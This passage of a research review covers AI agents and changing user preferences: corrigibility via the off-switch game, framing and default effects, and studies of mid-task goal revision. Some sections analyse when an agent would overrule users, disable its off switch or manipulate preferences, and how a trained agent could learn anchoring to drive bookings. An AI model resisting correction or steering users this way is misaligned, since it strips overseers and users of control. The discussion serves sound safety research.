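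Kanwal and Tran propose that a system should maximise an estimate of the person's well-being within limits set by her "meta-preferences", her preferences about how the system may change her. One limit applies to conflict between her short-term wants, goals, identity and values. For example, an agent shouldn't keep tempting her with upgrades that break a budget she cares about. Another requires "reflective endorsement", meaning that at the end she should not wish events had gone differently in some readily available way.

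That second test uses the user's final preferences, so Bob's conversion would pass it, because he ends up glad to see conspiracy theories. Kanwal and Tran therefore also need their separate limit on manipulation, and much of the difficulty lies in that limit. They present the proposal as a sketch. A working system would have to measure conflicts inside a person's mind, and someone would have to decide how much conflict to allow.

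### Why uncertainty gives an agent reason to accept correction

Whichever preferences the agent serves, the user has to be able to correct it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) analyze when an agent has a reason to allow correction. A robot in the game can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the user decide. The action is worth *U* to the user, and switching off is worth 0. The robot's objective is to do what is best for the user, but it is uncertain about *U*.

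If the human always makes the right choice for herself, the robot's gain from letting her decide, compared with its own best guess, is the smaller of two quantities:

- P(U > 0) × the average value of *U* when it is positive;
- P(U < 0) × the average loss when *U* is negative.

Neither can be negative, so the robot never loses by waiting, and it strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad for her. The argument is the same as for the value of information, since the robot learns from her decision whether *U* is positive.

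*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through a hotel example from the AI researcher Stuart Russell, in which an assistant believes that every value in a range is equally likely. The last column assumes that the user gives the wrong reply at a fixed rate, and shows the rate above which the assistant does better to book without asking. Neth calculates the lower figure, and the same method gives the higher one.

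| Possible value of the hotel to her | Book at once | Let her decide | Highest tolerable rate of wrong replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | About 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | About 1.2% |

An unsure assistant should defer even to a fairly unreliable user, but a confident one should overrule a user who is wrong once in 50 replies. An assistant with no doubt at all has reason to defer only to someone who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise proves that if the human's rationality is limited, only an uncertain robot will leave its off switch working.

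An assistant is sometimes right to overrule the human. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. But if an assistant can overrule people, whether it defers depends on its starting beliefs, and Neth points out that these are probably as hard to get right as the reward function. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that errors in the set of reward functions an agent considers can also remove its reason to obey a shutdown command. If a trip-planning agent's model doesn't include fear of flying, for example, the agent may treat "cancel the flight" as a mistake.

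Neth also distinguishes listening to the user from deferring to her. An ideal assistant that maximises expected utility loses nothing by hearing the user's answer if asking uses no time or other resources, but it may then ignore her. Agents that are especially averse to risk may prefer not to hear the answer.

The result also assumes that the human knows everything the robot does. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, drop this assumption. In their example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the assistant knows whether the code is the legacy or the modern kind. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0:

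| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the assistant always asks, she refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, and her average payoff is 1. If it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, her average payoff is 1.75. The second policy is therefore better for her, even though she is perfectly rational. When the assistant can tell her everything it has seen, she can safely make every decision. But Garber and colleagues show that limited communication can make the assistant defer less. A trip agent that proposes a train should at least mention that the connection is only eight minutes long.

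The off-switch game also assumes that consulting the user places no burden on her and that her decision is the agent's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an agent with other sources might disable the switch, learn from those sources and then decide for itself. The game has only one round. In a longer task, an agent that treats the user's preferences as fixed has less and less reason to accept correction as its confidence grows, while one that allows for them to change still has reason to accept it.

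Designers can't simply make an agent as uncertain as possible about the user's preferences, because it would then have little idea which action to propose. A better safeguard is to make shutdown independent of the agent's calculations. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified module works correctly, even if the rest of the agent's model is wrong. But Neth notes that an agent that always lets the user switch it off could still change her preferences to ones that are easier to satisfy.

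### Influence that nobody intended

An agent can also steer users through the form of its questions, even when it has no incentive to do so. Kanwal and Tran summarise research showing that people favour a medical treatment more when told how many patients survive than when told how many die, although the figures are equivalent. Survey answers also depend systematically on the wording and order of the questions. A traveller asked first about her budget may think of the whole trip as an expense, while one asked first about her meeting may think of it as a deadline.

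Anchoring is a related effect, in which a number that people have just seen pulls their own estimate towards it. Suppose the traveller would value an hour at €11 if nothing influenced her, and the first figure she sees moves her answer a quarter of the way towards it. If the agent first asks whether she would pay €5 to save an hour, her answer will be €9.50, and if it starts at €20, her answer will be €13.25. Before she buys anything, the flight is the better choice if she values an hour at more than €10, so the opening figure decides which ticket she gets. If people partly construct such values when asked, there may be no uninfluenced value of €11 for the agent to find.

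A default is the option that applies if the user does nothing. People often keep defaults because changing them takes effort or because they read them as advice. Suppose the agent preselects the night train, which 95% of type P users and 70% of type T users would leave in place. If the user keeps it, the probability of type P should rise from 60% to 67%. An agent that treats this as a free choice with a 3% error rate would raise the probability to 98%. At 67%, asking her is still worthwhile if a question carries a penalty of 1, as before. At 98% it isn't, so the agent would never detect that its default had produced the answer.

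Kanwal and Tran distinguish what the AI system does from how the interaction presents it, and make designers and institutions responsible for the presentation. This division is less clear for language-model agents, because the model often writes its own questions. If a company trains the model to increase completed bookings, the model may learn to open with a high figure or preselect an easy option without being told to.

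### How far remedies can go

Neutral wording helps, but no question is completely neutral, since it has to mention something first. An agent can instead vary the wording and see whether the answer changes. For example, it could work up from €5 in one question and down from €20 in another. If the traveller answered €9.50 and €13.25, that would show she has no firm view about the choice between train and flight, and the agent could then show her the two trips side by side. This takes more of her time, so it makes sense only for expensive decisions. For defaults, the agent can preselect the option that is easiest to undo and treat an untouched default as weak evidence of what the user wants.

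A log of revisions can reveal influence. For each change, it should record the old and new request, who raised the subject, and what the agent had just said or shown. If many users switch to one of the company's partner hotels right after the same question, an auditor should examine that question. One person's log can't show whether she would have changed her mind anyway, so the auditor would have to compare users randomly assigned to different wordings. A detailed record of when people give way would also help anyone who wants to manipulate them, so the company should restrict access to it.

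The most direct remedy is an objective that doesn't reward changing the user's preferences. Suppose the flights have sold out and the night train is worth 2 to a type T user. If the agent persuades her that time doesn't matter, the train becomes worth 10 to her. An agent scored by her final satisfaction gains 8 from persuading her, while one scored by the preferences she had before the conversation gains nothing.

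However, a strict version of this rule would hold the agent to her initial preferences and make it ignore real changes of mind. Designers can soften the rule by holding only her weights constant and letting new facts change her ranking. If the agent tells her truthfully that the train has quiet single cabins, and she already cared about sleep, it earns credit for the better match. The softer rule still doesn't help when her weights change for reasons unrelated to the agent.

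Limiting how a trip-planning agent persuades its user may be easier than giving it a perfect objective. The agent could suggest a change of priorities once, with its reasons, and not raise it again if the user declines. Before paying for anything because of a change it suggested, it could show her the original request next to the new one and ask which she wants. She might still choose the new one because of what the agent said, but she would at least see that her request had changed and who first suggested the change.

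## Whether mid-task revision improves outcomes for people

A user who compares her original request with a new one and picks the new one may or may not end up with a better trip. Whether researchers find an improvement depends on how they measure the result and what they compare it with.

### What counts as a better result

Studies of interactive systems use several kinds of measure:

- match to final preferences, such as whether a person got the flat she would choose after seeing every flat on offer;
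- objective task success, such as whether the right sum went to the right account;
- the person's own satisfaction or confidence;
- the time and effort she spent.

These measures can disagree about a single ticket change. Suppose a user cared mainly about price (type P) when the agent bought the night train, and now cares mainly about time (type T). Changing to the flight is worth 5 to her now, after the change penalty, and keeping the train is worth 2. Under her original preferences, the change lowers the value of her trip from 10 to −1. A test of whether the agent carried out her original request would count the change as a failure. She might also be equally happy with either trip, but have spent ten minutes getting the second one.

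Whether revision appears to help depends just as much on what it is compared with. Suppose instead that the user was type T all along, but a badly designed form made the agent think she was type P. Switching to the flight gains her 3 compared with keeping the train, but leaves her 5 worse off than if the agent had known her type from the start. Revision therefore helps by the first comparison, and the late change hurts by the second. The timing experiment by Gulati and colleagues compared late information with complete information, but its agents worked without human users.

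Many studies with people compare tasks done with and without user involvement. Users who are involved can revise a goal, but they also catch the agent's mistakes, supply missing facts and sometimes get in the way. If a user notices that the agent has entered the wrong travel date, she gets a better trip without changing her preferences. Other experiments compare two tools that both let people revise, so they test how well a tool supports revision rather than whether revision helps.

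### Finding the right flat

Some of the most careful measurements of how well choices match people's final preferences come from studies of example-critiquing, in which people react to proposed options. Viappiani, Faltings and Pu tested two versions of a student housing search tool that displayed six flats at a time. The basic version showed the six best matches to the user's stated preferences, and the other showed three matches and three suggestions chosen to bring out preferences the user hadn't stated.

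Forty students, most of whom had looked for a flat in the area before, used both versions, though not all in the same order. They then looked through all 100 flats and picked the one they thought best. Decision accuracy was the share of students who had already found that flat with the tool.

| Order | First search | Second search |
|---|---|---|
| Without suggestions, then with | 45% | 80% |
| With suggestions, then without | 72% | 67% |

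The researchers report an improvement of up to 78%, which is the relative increase from 45% to 80%. Some of it may come from searching a second time. The first searches give a fairer comparison because neither group had yet used the other version. In those searches, accuracy was 45% without suggestions and 72% with them. That gap is large, but with about 20 people in each group, it could be partly luck. The second group did no better on its second search, so practice alone probably doesn't explain the first group's improvement, although the second group also had less room to improve.

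The gain took no extra effort. First searches averaged 7 minutes 39 seconds with suggestions and 8 minutes 9 seconds without. In a separate online trial, 63 users went through about three rounds of revision with either version, but added 1.46 preferences with suggestions and 0.64 without.

Suggestions may have helped by reminding people of what they wanted. Among students who missed the best flat on their first search, 83% of those who stated more preferences the second time found it, compared with 45% of the rest. But the students chose how many preferences to state, and those who knew the housing market well may have both stated more and chosen better. A statistical test of whether the additional preferences accounted for the gain was inconclusive. Viappiani and colleagues think that people also stated better preferences. Or the suggestions may simply have shown students more varied flats,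 so some spotted the best one without revising anything.

Results on other measures were less clear. Students liked both versions about equally, at 4.1 out of 5. When asked which was more productive, 22 chose the version with suggestions, 13 chose the one with more matches and five had no opinion. When they used the version with suggestions, they picked flats that cost about 7% more. The researchers treat this as a sign of satisfaction, since people should pay more only for a flat they like better. But higher rents would also benefit a letting agency paid by commission, whether or not the tenants were better off.

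Even the final review of all 100 flats is an imperfect standard, because the students did it after using both tools. If people partly construct their preferences as they search, the tools may have influenced which flat the students called the best.

### Trade-offs and confidence

*Evaluating product search and recommender systems for E-commerce environments* (Pu, Chen and Kumar, 2008) compared critiquing with a ranked list that people could sort by price, size and other attributes. Twenty-two people used both tools on sets of 50 flats. They picked a favourite and then answered four questions about trade-offs. For one question, they had to find a flat that was about 100 francs cheaper and worse in no more than two other respects.

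People averaged about 2.0 errors over the four questions with the list and 0.8 with critiquing. On the two complex questions, which allowed up to two compromises, they averaged about 66 seconds with the list and 48 with critiquing. The statistics show that critiquing clearly reduced errors on the simple questions and time on the complex ones, but the reduction in errors on the complex questions could have been chance. This differs from the researchers' conclusion that the tools performed comparably on simple trade-offs and that critiquing reduced both time and errors on complex ones.

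Despite these results, 10 of the 22 people preferred the list, and more people felt sure of their answers with it than with the critiquing tool. Some complained that the tool's search engine "hides something from me", since it displayed only seven of the 50 flats. When people could scroll through the rest in a small trial, only one chose a flat from outside the top seven.

Pu and colleagues then built a version that displayed all 50 flats, with the seven best matches in larger type. Twenty people tried both critiquing tools. Their average confidence rose from about 88% to 94%, but the number of errors hardly changed. A trip agent could probably also raise its user's confidence by showing the fares it rejected, but that confidence would be poor evidence that the agent had picked the right fare.

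These experiments measured accuracy indirectly, on the assumption that people who examine more trade-offs make better decisions. The researchers also told participants which feature to improve. The results therefore show how easily people can carry out a revision once they know what they want, but not whether revising brings them closer to it.

### Editing an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025), the largest of these experiments on agents, had 248 participants. It compared four arrangements, with about 60 people in each, in which users were involved in planning, execution, both or neither. Those involved in planning could add, delete, rewrite and split the steps of the agent's plan, while the others accepted it as it was. Those involved in execution checked each action and could give feedback or specify a different action themselves, while the others let the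 agent work alone.

Everyone did the same six tasks in a simulated environment, in random order. The researchers chose three tasks with faulty plans and three with correct ones. They rated each plan from 1 to 5 and checked whether the execution produced the right result.

| Task | Plan quality, original and after user editing | Correct, no involvement | Planning only | Execution only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
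| Exchange currency | 2.0, 2.3–2.4 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | 3.0, 2.9 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | 3.0, 2.7–2.9 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5.0, 4.3–4.8 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | 5.0, 4.6–4.8 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | 5.0, 4.6–4.7 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8, 3.6–3.7 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

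Overall, involvement made no reliable difference to the share of correct results. The averages hide large effects in both directions, however.

The currency task needed two exchanges, but the original plan put both in one step. The system could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed an exchange unless the user split the step. About one in nine of the people who could split the step got the task right. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't match the request. People who checked each action could correct this, and they succeeded about four or five times as often as those who didn't.

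In the alarm task, the original plan was perfect, and letting people edit it reduced the success rate from 95% to 75% when the agent then worked alone. Editing a perfect plan can only lower its rating or leave it unchanged, which explains part of the fall in plan quality across the experiment. But the plans for the credit card and repair tasks, which had room for improvement, also got slightly worse on average.

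He and colleagues had expected that people who worked on a plan would look at it more critically. To test this, they asked participants whether they trusted each plan to give a correct result. Trust was "calibrated" if a participant trusted a perfect plan or distrusted a faulty one. On average, participants had calibrated trust in about half of the plans in every arrangement. Someone who trusted all six original plans without reading them would also have scored half, since three were perfect. For the faulty plans, only 3% to 27% of people had calibrated trust, depending on the task and the arrangement. Trust in the execution was calibrated about 65% of the time, again with little difference between arrangements. The researchers suggest that people trusted faulty plans because the text was well organised and plausible.

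People who could edit plans reported more mental demand, time pressure and frustration. Those involved in both stages took longer, and the researchers paid them for ten minutes beyond the estimated half hour. People with no involvement were the most confident, though their results were about as good as those of people involved in both stages.

He and colleagues conclude that involving users in execution helps more consistently than involving them in planning. That conclusion depends heavily on the trip to Japan, the only task in which checking the actions significantly increased the share of correct results. That part of the analysis also left out cases in which a user had already made the plan worse. This is reasonable for studying execution separately, but in real use those users would still face the consequences of the worse plan.

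The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, which is far weaker than current models, and it failed about a third of the time even with a perfect plan. A better agent would make fewer mistakes for users to correct, but users could still damage a good plan, so the case for involving them on tasks like these might now be weaker. However, a current model might notice that an edit contradicts the request and ask about it.

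The goals never changed, which is a more important limitation for the question of revision. The task descriptions came from an existing dataset, and the researchers judged the results against them, so a participant who would rather have gone to Japan a week later couldn't say so. Participants also couldn't return to the plan after execution began. One of them recommended allowing this, so that users could plan, test, observe the result, go back to planning, and test again.

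### Working with an agent on one's own task

*Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) gave people more freedom, letting both the user and the agent edit a shared document and send messages at any time. Ninety-nine people with relevant expertise or a practical need worked with a GPT-4o agent in 150 sessions, 50 each for planning a trip, analysing data and writing the related-work section of a research paper. Users then compared the joint result with one that a fully autonomous agent had produced from the initial request.

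| Task | Preferred the joint result | Satisfaction with the collaboration, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 86% | 3.78 |
| Data analysis | 74% | 4.06 |
| Related work | 66% | 3.06 |

The preference for the joint result was strongest in travel planning, where much depends on wishes that people leave out of their first request. In the related-work task, most people preferred the joint result. However, they were only lukewarm about producing it because they often had to direct the agent step by step, a problem that measuring only the final document would not have revealed.

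The comparison gives the collaborative agent two advantages. The autonomous agent received only the first request, while the collaborative one also received everything the user said later, so a longer first request might have produced much of the same gain. Users also judged a document they had helped to make, and people may value an outcome more because they chose it, as dissonance theory predicts.

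Shao and colleagues found communication failures by the agent in 65% of the sessions, such as not telling the user that a task was finished. In 16%, the agent failed to adapt to the preferences or working style that the user had shown during the session. Users still made sure that every task was finished.

Simulated users were less persistent. Working alone, GPT-4o finished 87% of the travel plans within 30 steps, but with a simulated user the best-designed version finished 74%. The finished plans scored higher with the simulated user, at 0.67 out of 1 compared with 0.59. If unfinished plans count as zero, GPT-4o did better alone, averaging 0.52 compared with 0.49 with the simulated user. By the same calculation, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still did better with the simulated user, at 0.64 compared with 0.57.

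Shao and colleagues also tested whether letting people step in at any time makes a difference. Professional travel planners and data analysts used two versions of the same agent. In one, user and agent could act whenever they liked, and in the other they took turns. Average satisfaction was higher without turns, at 3.95 versus 3.55 for travel and 4.25 versus 3.55 for data analysis. Ratings of the results rose by only two or three points out of 100.

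For each task, 70% of the 20 comparisons favoured the version without turns. If people had no real preference, a split at least that uneven would occur in about one in nine such samples, so this is weaker evidence of a preference than it looks. The higher satisfaction in travel planning is less likely to be chance. The agent was the same in both versions, so the experiment comes close to testing the value of being able to revise at any moment. It doesn't show what people would lose if they couldn't revise at all, because in the version with turns they could still change their requests on their turn.

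### When people improve on the AI and when they don't

Users made the alarm plans worse, which fits a broader pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, an AI system alone, and the two together.

The researchers expressed the results as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). One of the researchers says in an MIT Sloan account that many people would have expected the opposite.

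| Experiments | Combination compared with the better of the two alone |
|---|---|
| All | −0.23 |
| Choosing from a fixed set of options | −0.27 |
| Creating content | +0.19 |
| AI better than people | −0.54 |
| People better than AI | +0.46 |

The gain for creating content could be due to chance, because only 34 of the results concerned such tasks. The difference between cases where people were better alone and cases where the AI was better alone is much clearer. For example, in one set of experiments in the analysis, an AI system was 73% accurate both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI.

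In more than 95% of the systems, the human made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to rely on the AI and when to trust themselves.

The Plan-Then-Execute results look similar. Working alone, GPT-3.5-turbo succeeded on at least 95% of the alarm and flight tasks, and every form of user involvement lowered its success rate. It almost always failed on the currency exchange and Japan trip tasks when working alone, but the right form of involvement raised its success rate on them.

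For a trip agent, this suggests dividing the work. The user knows better than the agent how much she minds changing trains, while the agent is better at comparing 200 fares. Only three of the 106 experiments assigned separate parts of a task to the human and the AI in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 was too uncertain to rule out a loss.

The meta-analysis is not enough to determine how much a user should be able to revise. Whether a hotel is good depends partly on who is asking, unlike whether a hotel review is fake. The analysis also excluded tasks that researchers had tested only with the human and AI together. Finding someone a trip she likes may well be such a task, since an agent that knows nothing about her can't do it properly alone. The experiments also predate most agents that browse websites and buy things.

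### Is it the revision or the information?

The studies make different comparisons, and each has a weakness that limits what it can show about revision:

| Study | Design | Comparison | Result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Viappiani and colleagues | 40 students, both tools | Critiquing with and without suggestions | 72% and 45% found the best flat on the first search | Suggestions also showed people more varied flats |
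| Pu and colleagues | 22 people, both tools | Critiquing and a ranked list | 0.8 and 2.0 errors over four questions | Researchers assigned the trade-offs |
| He and colleagues | 248 people, four groups | Involvement in planning, execution, both or neither | 47% to 56% correct, with no reliable overall difference | Fixed goals and an old model |
| Shao and colleagues | 150 sessions, three tasks | Collaboration and an agent given only the first request | 66% to 86% preferred the joint result | The collaborative agent received more information |
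| Shao and colleagues | 20 comparisons per task | Stepping in at any time and taking turns | 70% preferred stepping in at any time | Small, and both versions allowed revision |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 106 experiments | Human and AI together and the better of the two alone | Worse together, g = −0.23 | Mostly tasks with fixed options |

None of these separates the effect of revising a goal from the effect of supplying more information, partly because the two usually happen together. Faltings and colleagues describe a flat search in which a user notices that one flat is very close to public transport and adds a preference for a short walk to the bus. She learns a fact about the flat and revises her stated preferences at the same moment. If she ends up with a better flat, either could be the cause.

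In the social media study by Popowski and colleagues, people hardly did better on a second attempt at describing a feed when they had only written advice, while specific questions helped. A chance to revise may therefore do little unless something prompts the person to see what is missing. But everyone in the study revised before seeing a feed, so it is weak evidence about people who revise after watching an agent work.

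Field data also can't show whether mid-task revision improves outcomes. Anthropic counted how often users of its coding agent interrupted to change the requirements, but nobody knows how those tasks would have turned out if the users hadn't interrupted.

An experiment with real trips could separate the effect of being able to revise a request from the effect of learning relevant facts late. People would be randomly assigned to three groups, all using the same agent and learning the same facts about fares and journeys. The first group would learn the facts after the agent had made its first booking, and could then change their requests. The second would learn them at the same point but have to keep their original requests. The third would learn them before making any request. Comparing the first two groups would show how much being able to revise helps, and comparing the first and third would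 show how much people lose by learning the facts late.

The researchers would need to record each person's preferences before the booking, after they learn the new facts and after the trip, because the ranking of the groups might depend on which preferences are used to judge the outcomes. Participants should also pay for the trips and take them, since a traveller who has only imagined a night train may not know whether she was right to give it up.
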